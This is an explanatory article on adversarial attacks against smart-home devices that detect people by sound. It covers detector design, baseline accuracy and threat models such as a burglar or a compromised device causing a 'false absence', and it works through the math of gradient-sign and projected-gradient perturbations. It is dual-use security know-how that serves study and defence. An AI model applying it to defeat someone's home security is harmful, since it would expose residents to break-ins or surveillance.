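# Adversarial attacks on sound-based person detection in smart homes

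## How home devices detect people by sound, and what an attack on them is

Some home devices use sound to detect whether anyone is in a room and act on the result. For example, a smart speaker in a living room might switch off the lights and arm the burglar alarm after its microphones pick up no sign of a person for several minutes. Someone reading there would be left in the dark and might set off the alarm by getting up. This error, in which the device reports an empty room when a person is there, is called a false absence. A false presence is the opposite error, a report of a person in an empty room. Devices can make both errors on their own, but an attack is a deliberate attempt to cause one by altering the sound that reaches the microphone.

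The scene combines two features that Amazon has offered separately on its Echo speakers. Amazon's *How Do Alexa Occupancy Routines Work?* describes routines that can turn off the lights after about seven minutes without a sign of anyone. The alarm comes from Alexa Guard, an older home-security feature. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Ring devices help save puppy from house fire*, Guard could arm a linked Ring alarm when the resident set Guard to Away mode, but not in response to silence alone.

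### Two ways to sense a person

A passive device only records, and a classifier tries to recognise sounds people make, such as talking, walking, typing and coughing. In active acoustic sensing, the device emits its own sound, usually ultrasound, and infers presence or motion from the echoes.

Amazon has used both active and passive detection. Its occupancy routines rely partly on ultrasound, which some Echo devices emit and then pick up with their ordinary microphones, according to Amazon's *What Is Presence Detection?* Guard used passive detection, and in *New ways Alexa makes life simpler and more convenient*, Amazon promised that it would send alerts for footsteps, talking, coughing, a running faucet or a closing door while the residents were out. Guard has since been discontinued, according to Asurion's *How to keep your home secure without Alexa Guard*. For its paid replacement, Amazon's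 *Sound Detection FAQs* list only smoke alarms, carbon monoxide alarms and breaking glass. Human sounds have also triggered household routines, and TechRadar's *How to set up and use Alexa sound detection* mentions snoring, coughing and a crying baby.

Chae and Son (2026), in *From Sound to Occupancy*, distinguish human-sound detection from occupancy inference. Human-sound detection means deciding whether a short stretch of audio contains a sound made by a person. Occupancy inference means deciding whether someone is present, even if they make no sound. Starting a routine when somebody coughs is much easier than concluding from a lack of coughs that nobody is home. For example, a reader who turns a page every four minutes is present the whole time but audible for only a few seconds of it. Much of the attack research concerns a third task, sound event detection, which means naming the sounds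 in a recording and marking when each starts and stops.

### One second of audio

Chae and Son designed their system for offices and tested part of it on data from homes. They describe the system in enough detail to follow one second of sound, such as a cough, from the microphone to the light switch.

The microphone measures air pressure 16,000 times in one second. Software cuts the resulting list of numbers into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each window in 64 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as the human ear tells them apart. The software then takes the logarithm of each energy so that quiet sounds stay visible beside loud ones. The result is a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of sound energy with 64 rows for the frequency bands and 100 columns for time. A cough shows up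 as a short burst across many rows.

The device then removes background noise by subtracting, in each frequency band, the 10th-percentile sound level of the surrounding ten seconds. This removes steady sounds, such as a refrigerator's hum, but keeps brief ones, such as a cough. Chae and Son note that when sound fills the whole ten seconds, this level no longer describes the empty room, and they did not treat that case separately. An attacker who can play a continuous sound therefore influences both the signal and the level subtracted from it.

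Next comes a neural network, a function whose many adjustable numbers (its parameters) training has set from labelled examples. This one is small, with 0.59 million parameters. It condenses the grid into an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarises the second, 32 of them in the standard version. A further small network turns the embedding into 16 class probabilities. Thirteen of the classes count as human sounds, among them speech, coughing, typing, a page turning and a door slamming. The other three are an alert tone, a ringing phone and a printer. Each class gets its own probability between 0 and 1, and several can be high at once. The human-sound score of the second is simply the largest of the thirteen:

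*score = max(p₁, p₂, …, p₁₃)*

If the cough gets 0.8 and no other human class gets more than 0.2, the score is 0.8. The detector then compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the detector classifies this second of audio as containing a human sound.

To tell whether a room is still occupied after it goes quiet, Chae and Son use a second model with a memory. It reads the stream of embeddings directly, rather than the yes-or-no result, and tracks whether the room is occupied. In the version they tested on homes, the memory reaches back 11.4 hours, because sound in those homes clustered around arrivals and departures, with long quiet stretches between. The model then sends the occupancy state, occupied or vacant, to the automation that controls lights or heating.

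Amazon Science's *The science behind an Amazon Echo feature that helped save a puppy* describes a different arrangement for Guard. A network on the speaker had a separate output for each kind of sound. When one fired, the speaker sent the audio to a larger model in the cloud for a second check.

These designs make some errors easier to cause than others. An attacker can fake a human sound in a silent second by pushing any one of Chae and Son's thirteen probabilities over the threshold, but hiding a cough requires keeping all thirteen under it. A timer can widen this gap. If a purely passive detector used a seven-minute timer like Amazon's, one fake cough every few minutes would keep the lights on indefinitely, while turning them off would require suppressing every human sound for seven minutes. That would be easier if the person were reading quietly, since there would be few sounds to suppress.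 Guard's cloud check made faking a sound harder than hiding one. A fake footstep had to fool both the model on the speaker and the one in the cloud, but hiding a real footstep required fooling only the speaker's model, because sounds it missed never reached the cloud.

It is unknown how many seconds an attacker would have to alter to change a learned occupancy model's verdict. Chae and Son evaluated their two stages separately, on different data, and excluded attacks on the device itself. Their adversary threatens privacy by reading what the device transmits, but does not try to change the verdict.

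Sound may also be only one of several signals a device uses to detect people, and a sound that fools the audio classifier does not affect a camera. Amazon lists audio, a camera, ultrasound, Wi-Fi radar and an accelerometer for its newer Echo devices, though not every model has all of them.

### Computed perturbations and plain noise

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the signal, computed to make a model give a wrong output. The attacker works out which small changes to the waveform move the model's probabilities toward the output they want, and adds them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the altered input, an adversarial example, as similar to the original but able to change the model's predictions to the attacker's choice. The change can be very selective. In *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, Su, Jin and colleagues (2025) illustrate their attack on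 sound event detectors with a clip where the goal is to delete "door open" from the output and insert "dog barking" without changing the other labels.

Masking noise is ordinary noise, such as a vacuum cleaner's, that drowns out another sound. Its effect doesn't depend on the detection model, and a human listener in the same room would also miss a cough masked this way. In *Presence Detection Isn't Working as Expected*, Amazon warns, as a troubleshooting tip rather than a security notice, that background noise, including music, can affect the accuracy of its ultrasonic sensing.

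The research literature does not always distinguish computed perturbations from ordinary noise. *Audio Attacks and Defenses against AED Systems* (2021) tests classifiers for security-related sounds against what it calls adversarial examples, which are made with background noise and white noise. But in earlier work by Subramanian and colleagues, cited in Ntalampiras's *Adversarial Attacks Against Audio Surveillance Systems*, white noise was the most efficient defence against computed perturbations of non-speech audio.

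Both results can be right, because enough hiss drowns out a breaking window, while a little leaves the window audible but scrambles a perturbation that depends on fine details of the waveform. *Adversarial Example Devastation and Detection on Speech Recognition System* (2021) gives an example using DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text model. Adding random noise to a normal recording left the transcript misspelt but recognisable. When noise was added to an attacked recording, it undid the attack, and the transcript went back to a garbled version of what the speaker had said.

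A claim that "adversarial noise" defeats a detector can mean that the noise was designed to exploit a flaw in the model, or merely that it was loud. If it was merely loud, the experiment found the detector's noise limit, which every detector has, and provides little evidence of a flaw in the model. Anyone with a radio could cause this failure. The remedy would be a better-placed microphone or training on noisier rooms. Adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked examples, addresses a different problem, and adding noise as a defence would make this one worse.

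A simple control is to play ordinary noise at the same signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as the attack, meaning the strength of the original sound relative to the added sound in decibels, and count how often the detector fails. Only failures beyond that count are evidence that the computation made the added sound more effective. A careful control also matches the attack's spectrum, because noise in the frequency range of a cough masks the cough better than equally strong noise at other frequencies.

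For the active route, *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) similarly distinguishes jamming, which is high-power interference, from spoofing, in which the attacker generates false signals that the sensor accepts as genuine.

### What the attacker knows, and how the sound gets in

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters. NIST calls the assumptions behind such attacks very strong and says the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most observe the model's outputs. NIST considers these the most practical attacks because they need only the interfaces that any user has.

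An attacker may have little access even to the outputs of the model in a home speaker. Many black-box methods send a model thousands of inputs and read a probability each time, but someone watching a house from the street learns only that the lights went off, some minutes after the fact. Attackers usually get around this through transfer, which means computing a perturbation on another model and hoping it also works on the one in the house.

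In an over-the-air attack, the attacker plays the sound aloud and the device's microphone picks it up. Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) noted in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* that in most studies the attacker can alter the classifier's input directly, whereas a sound played in a room must also remain effective despite background noise and reverberation.

Timing is a further obstacle. Su and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a security system that misses the sound of a door being forced during a break-in. But their method is white-box and computes each perturbation for one particular recording, so a burglar using it as published would need the sound of the door being forced before forcing it. A universal perturbation removes that requirement because it is meant to work on many different input sounds. Abdoli and colleagues showed that such perturbations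 exist for classifiers of environmental sounds and speech, and thought their impact could be very strong if they were played over the air.

### Who might want to do this

*Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) traces a voice assistant from its microphone through the router and the cloud to third-party apps and linked devices, and treats every component as a potential point of attack. Someone who controls the cloud account could change the occupancy state without using any sound. NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity. The attackers described below all use sound.

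| Attacker | Aim | Knowledge of the model | Access to the microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar outside | False absence during a break-in | Black-box, though the same device may be on sale | Sound through a door, wall or window |
| Malicious app, or media playing in the home | Either error | Black-box, relying on transfer | A phone, a television or the speaker itself plays the sound indoors |
| Compromised device nearby | Either error, at a chosen moment | Black-box, with a view of how the home reacts | Close range for days on end, often with a microphone of its own |
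| Resident who wants not to be sensed | False absence, or hiding one personal trait | Usually black-box, with unlimited time to experiment | Same room, with the device in reach |

A burglar outside the house is the most obvious attacker, but probably the one in the worst position. Walls weaken sound, especially at high frequencies, and the burglar gets little feedback and few attempts. An attacker who has compromised a television or tablet in the living room avoids these problems and can play a sound, check whether the lights change, and try again the next day.

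An attacker could plausibly work through an app, since *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) lists several known ways to activate a malicious app on a smart speaker. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor weaknesses, documents that microphones respond to ultrasound and suitably modulated laser light as well as audible sound, so an attacker could also use those signals.

The resident is an unusual attacker because they could mute the device instead. Perturbation makes sense if they want the assistant to keep working but infer less about them, or if someone else controls the device. *Privacy against Real-Time Speech Emotion Detection via Acoustic Adversarial Evasion* (Testa, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) addresses the first case, using altered sound to keep smart speakers from detecting a person's emotions. This is a more modest goal than hiding a person, because the device may still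 detect that someone is talking.

### Where the evidence comes from

Few published attacks directly target a complete occupancy detector, from the microphone to the decision that a space is occupied or empty, and there appear to be none for homes. Researchers have instead attacked related systems, some more similar to home occupancy detectors than others.

The most similar work to the passive route is by Su and colleagues. Inserting an event into a sound event detector's output resembles a false presence, and deleting one resembles a false absence, but the detectors they attacked only list events and do not track occupancy. Ntalampiras attacked a classifier that separates gunshots and car crashes from ordinary street noise, and found false alarms much easier to produce than missed events. That agrees with the reasoning about thresholds above, although a gunshot is far louder and more distinctive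 than a page turning, so a missed page turn may be easier to cause. Bhattacharya, Manousakas and colleagues (2020) came closer to the home setting in *Countering Acoustic Adversarial Attacks in Microphone-equipped Smart Home Devices*. They studied audio recognition models with such devices in mind and saw error rates as high as 100% under attack, but their tasks did not include deciding whether anyone was home.

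Glass-break alarms and wake-word detectors, the small models that detect a word such as "Alexa", also matter because they are parts of real products that researchers can test by playing sounds at them. Amazon's wake-word detection is fairly directly linked to sound detection, since the company says that Echo devices use the same technology to recognise alarm sounds. But a wake word is one short, fixed pattern, while the sounds of a person at home range from a sneeze to the noise of a drawer, so an attack that suppresses wake-word detection may not suppress detection of a person. Experiments on ultrasonic sensing are less relevant still. They apply only to active detection, where the attacker has to disturb or fake an echo and the person may not be making any sound to hide.

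## How well the detectors work without an attacker

To judge an attack's effect, we need to know how often the detector fails without it. At least one published detector could miss four coughs out of ten with no attacker present, so the same miss rate while an attacker plays a sound would not show that the attack worked.

### Detecting the sounds people make

Chae and Son made their training data in software by mixing isolated sounds, such as coughs, keystrokes and page turns, into recordings of empty rooms. They added read speech to about 40% of the scenes and gave every sound the echoes of the room it was supposed to be in. They trained their encoder, the network that produces the embeddings, on about 400 hours of this material.

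They then tested how well the human-sound score, the largest of the thirteen human-class probabilities, matched the label of each second. One test used synthetic scenes from three new rooms. Another used 54 two-minute mixtures that the organisers of a public sound-recognition contest assembled in 2016. The most realistic test used 11 recordings, totalling less than 27 minutes, from real offices where people had performed a script of sounds one at a time.

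The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen second containing a human sound gets a higher score than a randomly chosen second without one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the real offices, the encoder reached 0.87. For comparison, Chae and Son gave the same small classifier a much simpler input, the average and spread of each frequency band over the second, and it reached 0.76.

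An AUC involves no threshold, but a device that switches lights needs one. The F1 score measures performance at a particular threshold, here 0.5. It combines precision, the share of flagged seconds that really contain a human sound, with recall, the share of human-sound seconds that the detector flags:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

The encoder's F1 in the real offices was 0.50. A detector that flagged every second of audio would score 0.59, because 42% of the seconds contain a human sound, which would give it a precision of 0.42 and a recall of 1.

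| Test set | AUC, simple input | AUC, encoder | F1, encoder | F1 if every second is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scenes, new rooms | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Contest mixtures | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Real offices | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

An F1 of 0.50 does not by itself show whether the detector mostly missed human sounds or mostly raised false alarms. Given its AUC, it is safe to assume that the detector flagged seconds with a human sound at least as often as seconds without one. Under that assumption, it missed between 37% and 67% of the human sounds. Its threshold was too high for these rooms, although it ranked the seconds well.

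A better threshold would help a lot. Chae and Son left out speech, the easiest class, and found that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the encoder missed 22% of the remaining human sounds and raised a false alarm in 22% of the other seconds. Finding that threshold takes some knowledge of the room, and they conclude that each room and model needs its own calibration. They plan to calibrate when the building is empty, such as at night. That suits an office, but people are most likely to be home at night.

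Differences in background noise and microphone gain cause part of the calibration problem. Noise-floor normalisation, which subtracts each band's 10th-percentile level, reduces the effect of both. It cancels gain because the energies are logarithms. If one microphone is twice as sensitive as another, its log energies and their 10th percentile are higher by the same constant, which the subtraction removes. In the real offices, normalisation raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.87 and doubled the F1 from 0.25 to 0.50. It also adds a delay of up to ten seconds, because the device has to wait for the block to finish.

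F1 can also fall sharply while AUC stays the same. Chae and Son trained one variant of the encoder to hide who was speaking. Its AUC in the real offices stayed at 0.87, but its F1 fell to 0.24. An attack study that counts failures at a fixed threshold could therefore be measuring the effect of a badly set threshold rather than the attack, unless it also counts failures on unaltered sound.

### From sounds to an occupied home

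The second half of the design, the model with a memory, needs recordings labelled with whether anyone was home. *A high-fidelity residential building occupancy detection dataset* (Jacoby, Tan and colleagues, 2021) provides such labels for six homes in Boulder, Colorado. The researchers placed sensors with microphones and cameras in living rooms and kitchens and near front doors, but not in bedrooms or bathrooms. The residents' phones recorded when they left and returned, with a paper sign-in sheet as backup. The researchers then used the camera images to correct periods wrongly marked as vacant.

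To protect the residents, Jacoby and colleagues published only an envelope of the audio, 80 numbers per second that follow its loudness. Nobody can recover words from the envelope, but it lacks the frequency detail that Chae and Son's encoder needs. So Chae and Son gave their memory model loudness statistics for each ten seconds of audio instead of the embeddings a real device would supply.

The neural model was trained on five homes and tested on the sixth, and this was repeated for every home. Its average AUC was 0.75, with individual homes between about 0.67 and 0.83. A much simpler method, logistic regression on the time of day and on loudness averages reaching back at most two hours, did equally well. The neural model's main advantage was that it could learn from fewer labelled days. Its false-absence rate (the share of occupied periods it classified as vacant) and false-presence rate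 (the reverse) averaged 32%, which is a balanced accuracy of 0.68.

The F1 of 0.72 is weak because these homes were occupied between 47% and 82% of the time. A device that always reported someone home would average an F1 of 0.82, even though it would never turn the heating down when the home was empty.

Detecting audible activity in the same homes was much easier. Jacoby and colleagues labelled a sample of clips "noisy" if they could hear talking, movement or cooking, and "quiet" otherwise. A simple classifier sorted the published envelopes with 75% to 99% accuracy, depending on the home. The classifier had an advantage in this test because it had trained on other clips from the same home. Audible activity also differs from occupancy, since a clip recorded while the only resident is asleep is correctly labelled "quiet" even though the home is occupied.

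Loudness alone is a poor guide to occupancy. Chae and Son averaged it over half an hour and got AUCs between 0.39 and 0.70. In two homes the AUC was below 0.5, meaning that a random empty moment tended to be louder than a random occupied one. Neither home had a pet to explain the noise, and shifting the labels by up to twelve hours revealed no clock error.

All the homes were loudest in the ten minutes after someone arrived and the ten minutes before someone left. Chae and Son did not test why, but the likely reason is that people put down bags, talk and start cooking when they come in, and walk around collecting their things before they leave. The sensors picked up these sounds because they were near the doors and in the shared rooms. There were no microphones in the bedrooms, where the same people then spent eight silent hours.

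A model that relies on memory could wrongly report absence for hours after missing an arrival, so an attacker would presumably concentrate on the few minutes around one. In Jacoby and colleagues' own system, which combined several sensors, most misses came at night, when people were sleeping or reading. It is less clear how long the memory has to be. Chae and Son's model had a much longer memory than the features with a two-hour limit, but did no better in AUC.

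These home results are weak evidence of how the complete design would perform. The encoder has been tested only on sounds in offices, and the memory model only on loudness in homes, because Chae and Son knew of no public dataset that pairs office audio with occupancy labels. Joining the stages could improve on 0.75, since embeddings carry far more information than a loudness envelope. When Chae and Son gave their sound classifier the same kind of envelope in the real offices, its AUC was only 0.62. Joining the stages could also reduce performance if the encoder makes errors in an unfamiliar home, because the memory model carries each mistake forward for hours.

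### Telling an empty room from a quiet one

One well-known public dataset does contain full audio from a home with a label for absence. *DCASE 2018 Challenge* (Dekkers, Vuegen and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest based on a week of recordings of one person living in a holiday home. Entrants had to sort ten-second clips from the combined living room and kitchen into nine classes, including cooking, working, watching TV and absence. "Absence" means nobody was in that room, although the person might be audible elsewhere in the house. Another class, "other", means the person was in the room but doing none of the listed activities.

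In the published DCASE results, the two best teams' systems detected absence well, with F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.92 on recordings from microphones that were not used in training. The same systems scored 0.54 and 0.58 on "other", the class for someone who is present but doing nothing in particular. This situation is hard to recognise, and a home detector has to handle it every evening.

Detectors also seem to struggle when a person is working quietly. In a weaker entry from one of those teams, the score dropped to 0.59 for absence and 0.69 for working, while cooking and watching TV stayed above 0.95. The system may have confused a person at a desk with an empty room, which would lower both scores.

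In *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities*, Nicolaou and Efstratiou (2026) reused these recordings to test a deliberately simple classifier. It recognised 80% of the empty-room clips, but about a third of the clips it classified as empty had someone in the room (precision 0.65). That share would be different in daily life, because the researchers capped the number of clips per class and most homes are empty more often than their sample was.

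Across all nine activities, predictions from single clips were correct 70% of the time, and taking a majority vote over the clips from a whole activity raised this to 81%. A device in a home would gain less from voting because it would not know where one activity ends and the next begins.

When Nicolaou and Efstratiou mixed recordings of people reading aloud into the clips, the share of empty-room clips that the classifier recognised as empty fell from 80% to 4%. The recordings were not designed to fool the classifier, which had learned to associate speech with company or television. A talk radio left on in an empty kitchen would plausibly have the same effect, so any attack meant to make an empty room seem occupied should be shown to work better than ordinary speech.

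A radio can cause the opposite error in a system that stops recording whenever it detects speech. Nicolaou and Efstratiou had earlier worked on a project that used this design to protect the privacy of the residents it monitored in three care homes. They explain that such a system can miss large parts of a resident's day when a radio is playing.

### Detecting a silent person from echoes

These passive systems are all poor at detecting a person who makes no sound. Active acoustic sensing can detect a silent person because the body absorbs, scatters and blocks sound from a loudspeaker. These effects change the room impulse response, which is the direct sound and then the echoes that a microphone would record if the loudspeaker played one very short click. Software can compute this response from an ordinary recording of a longer sound if it has the signal that the loudspeaker played.

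In *SOUND CAM*, Wang, Clarke and colleagues (2023) tested how much it helps a detector to have the original sound that was played. They put a loudspeaker in the corner of a room and ten microphones around the edge, and played music with and without a silent person standing in the room. A neural network then classified the room as empty or occupied. It was right 98% to 100% of the time when given the room response computed from the known music, even with a single microphone. It was right 55% to 77% of the time when given the raw recording without the original music. With two seconds of silence instead of music, it scored 50%, which is chance, and the best of the simpler models reached 59%.

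A smart speaker that emits its own ultrasound has the advantage of knowing the signal. But other conditions in the experiment also favoured the method. The detection test used one room, with 15 centimetres of foam on the walls, and one person who always stood upright facing the same way. The loudspeaker and microphones were also placed apart, so the person could stand between them, whereas a smart speaker has both in one casing.

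Small changes to the room also reduced accuracy. In a related test, Wang and colleagues trained models to locate the person, and the best one was off by less than 20 centimetres on average. When they added or removed four fabric panels, every model's average error was at least a metre. They did not repeat the detection test with the panels, but a home, where people move chairs and open doors, is a harder setting for these models than a laboratory.

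In *Sensitivity of Room Impulse Responses in Changing Acoustic Environment*, Prawda (2025) examined why the method works by comparing successive responses from the same laboratory as the person moved between positions. The responses differed more at higher frequencies, probably because a body disturbs short wavelengths more. This favours using ultrasound. When the person blocked the direct path to a microphone, the responses in some bands had almost nothing in common. In a different room, Prawda found that moving sound-absorbing panels changed the response nearly 500 times as much as drifting air did, so a detector should rarely mistake draughts or temperature changes for a large change in the room.

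Prawda reports no detection accuracy. Comparing successive responses misses someone who sits still, because that person changes nothing from one response to the next. A device could instead compare each response with a stored one from the empty room, but it may then mistake a moved armchair for a person.

*BGM2Pose* (2025) extended the use of known music to estimating a person's posture, frame by frame, from background music played through ordinary speakers. But posture estimation assumes that somebody is there, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 detection test in furnished homes with people sitting, sleeping or moving about.

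### What the tests count as correct

In all three of Chae and Son's office tests, the labels mark sounds rather than presence. A silent second counts as negative even if someone is sitting at the desk, so a detector can score perfectly without ever detecting a person reading quietly. The AUC of 0.87 therefore estimates how well the system detects audible activity and does not measure how often it reports an occupied room as empty.

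The labels cause a different problem for false presence. Two of the three tests had no person in the room. Software mixed recorded coughs and keystrokes into a background, and flagging them counted as a correct detection. If an attacker played the same recorded cough through a loudspeaker in an empty living room, flagging it would be a false presence, and a detector that did better on the benchmark would make this mistake more reliably. This attack needs no adversarial perturbation, and no change of threshold would stop it without also missing real coughs.

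Clean tests also measure average performance on sounds that were not chosen to cause errors, as an attacker's would be. An AUC of 0.96 means that a randomly drawn human sound scores higher than a randomly drawn other sound about 96% of the time. It does not show how far a particular cough scores above the detection threshold, or how small a change to the waveform would push it below. Detectors with the same AUC can differ widely in how easily such changes fool them, and a detector with a higher AUC may be easier to fool than one with a lower AUC.

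## How a small perturbation changes the decision

Attacking a neural network uses much the same mathematics as training one. In training, software measures how wrong the network's output is for a recording and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. An attacker instead adjusts the recording to increase the error.

### The attacker's problem

Let *x* be one second of audio, a list of 16,000 numbers between −1 and 1. Suppose for now that the detector *f* outputs a single probability *p* that *x* contains a human sound. The correct answer *y* is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The loss *L* measures the detector's error and equals −log *p* when *y* is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) when *y* is 0. For a real cough, the loss is 0.11 if the detector outputs 0.90 and 1.31 if it outputs 0.27.

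The attacker adds a perturbation *δ*, which is also a list of 16,000 numbers. Bhattacharya and colleagues state the problem for smart-home audio as finding the *δ* that

*maximises L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i*

Here *ε* is the largest change allowed in any one sample. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could subtract the cough and leave silence.

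Bhattacharya and colleagues describe a limit of 0.001 as "virtually inaudible". That is about 33 of the 32,768 steps that a 16-bit recording has on either side of zero. But the limit is the same however loud the sound is. A perturbation of ±0.001 in every sample is 40 dB weaker than speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1, but only 14 dB weaker than a page turn with a typical amplitude of 0.005. A change that nobody would notice under a spoken command might therefore be audible next to the quiet sounds that reveal a person reading.

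The same optimisation problem covers both errors. For a false absence, *x* contains a real human sound and *y* is 1. For a false presence, *x* is one second of audio from an empty room and *y* is 0. Su and colleagues define their attack on sound event detectors by the output the attacker wants, 0 to delete an event or 1 to insert one, and minimise the loss against that target.

### One step along the gradient

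The gradient of the loss, written ∇ₓ*L*, is a list of 16,000 slopes. Each one gives the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding sample increases. Anyone who knows the parameters can compute all the slopes at once with backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method:

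*δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))*

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so every sample changes by the full *ε* in the direction that raises the loss. The limit applies to each sample separately, so changing one sample less would not let the attacker change another more.

An invented detector shows how such small changes add up. It multiplies each sample by a fixed weight and sums the results:

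*z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆₀₀₀x₁₆₀₀₀ + b*

The constant *b* shifts the sum *z*, which is called the logit. The detector converts the logit to a probability with *p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A probability of 0.90 corresponds to a logit of 2.20.

To hide a cough, the attacker has to lower *z*. The method subtracts 0.001 from every sample with a positive weight and adds 0.001 to every sample with a negative weight, so all 16,000 changes push *z* down. If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.2, the total is

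*change in z = 16,000 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 3.2*

The perturbation lowers the logit from 2.20 to −1.00, and the probability that someone is present from 0.90 to about 0.27. Reversing every sign in the perturbation would raise the probability for a second of audio with nobody present from 0.05 to 0.56.

If the attacker instead picks each sign by tossing a coin, most of the changes cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of samples. When all the weights have the same absolute value, the typical total is √16,000 × 0.2 × 0.001, or about 0.025, which moves the probability by about 0.002. Both perturbations change each sample by the same absolute amount, but the aligned one shifts the total about 126 times as much. Random noise would have to be 42 dB stronger to match it.

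This factor applies to linear detectors in general, including the invented one. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that their robustness to random noise is about √*d* times their robustness to worst-case perturbations, where *d* is the number of input values. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat.

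Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker with partial control, who can combine only *m* randomly chosen directions out of *d*. That attacker needs a perturbation √(*d*/*m*) times the worst-case size. With 1% of the directions, the factor is 10, far below the 126 for pure noise. Someone playing sound into a room also has partial control, but a loudspeaker's limits are not random, so the formula gives only a rough idea of how much larger their perturbation must be.

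Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a linear model, one step of the method gives the most damaging perturbation within the limit.

### Why real networks take more steps

The invented detector could not work as a product. Wiring a microphone with reversed polarity would flip the sign of every sample, and therefore of the weighted sum, even though the cough would sound the same. Real detectors avoid this by squaring to compute energies, and then take logarithms.

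The network that processes the spectrogram is also nonlinear. In Chae and Son's encoder, many units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. The network acts on the spectrogram like a weighted sum until a unit switches between these two states, which changes the weights. The weights in the example therefore correspond to the slopes at one recording, and these slopes hold only for recordings close to it.

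This also explains part of the timing problem for attackers. The best perturbation for a linear detector is the same for every sound, but for a real detector it depends on the recording. A universal perturbation therefore works less well on each sound than one made for that sound.

Researchers disagree about how far an input can move before the gradient changes much. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that in large convolutional networks with random parameters, a single gradient step flips the decision with a probability of at least 95%. The step's norm is about 1/√*d* of the input's, where *d* is the number of samples. For 16,000 samples, that is 0.8% times a constant that the theorem does not specify. The proof relies on the gradient barely changing over such a short distance. It covers only untrained networks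 with smooth activation functions, so it does not apply to Chae and Son's encoder, which is trained and uses non-smooth ones.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, studied trained image classifiers along the straight line from an image to its successfully attacked version. The line crossed many linear pieces, more than a line of the same length in a random direction typically did. The slopes along the way differed from those at the start by more than 250% on average. They conclude that this refutes the main assumption of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. A single attack step had still fooled the classifier in these cases, so the slopes at the start can be useful even where they are inaccurate.

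The natural remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the slopes after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent, a standard test:

*δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x + δ), y)))*

The arrow means the result replaces the old *δ*. The step size *α* is smaller than *ε*, and the clip function cuts any change larger than *ε* back to the limit. The fast gradient sign method is the single-step version.

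The loss has many separate peaks within the limit, and the method may climb any of them. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The peaks were far apart but similar in height, so an attacker has little reason to look for the highest. However, a failed attack is only weak evidence that a detector is secure, because a better search might still succeed.

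Attacks on sound classifiers also work better with more steps. Bhattacharya and colleagues attacked three models that recognise ten spoken commands. With a perturbation limit of 0.1, one step produced error rates of 80% to 88%, and twenty steps produced 100% on all three models. That limit is a hundred times the one in the worked example, so these figures are weak evidence of how well quiet attacks work.

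Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, included the noise control that many studies lack. They attacked five models that assign a recording to one of 41 classes:

| Added sound | Labels changed | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 21% | 20 dB |
| One gradient step | 31% | 20 dB |
| Two methods with many steps | over 99% | 42 and 46 dB |

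The one-step attack did only slightly better than plain noise, far from the factor of 126 in the linear example. The methods with many steps changed almost every label with perturbations 13 to 20 times smaller in amplitude. Like projected gradient descent, they recompute the slopes as they go, but they look for the smallest perturbation that works.

All these attacks altered audio files, and any change of label counted as a success. An attack that changed a label from "cough" to "laughter" would have counted, even though it would not have hidden the person.

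### Raising one class or lowering thirteen

Chae and Son's score is the largest of 13 human-class probabilities, so the two errors require different things of the attacker:

*false presence: p꜀ > threshold for at least one human class c*

*false absence: p꜀ ≤ threshold for every human class c*

To cause a false absence, a single perturbation therefore has to satisfy thirteen conditions. Attacks on image classifiers that assign several labels at once have similar goals. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) included attacks that remove the single label "person", which is only one condition. The "hiding all" attack in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) is more like a false absence here because it suppresses every label.

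When a second of audio contains only a cough, twelve of the thirteen conditions probably hold already, and the attacker only has to avoid breaking them. But *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) points out that a perturbation computed to flip chosen labels may also change many others. Lowering "cough" could raise "clear throat", and the score would stay high. An attacker who knows the model can include all thirteen classes in the loss, but one limited perturbation then has to work for all of them.

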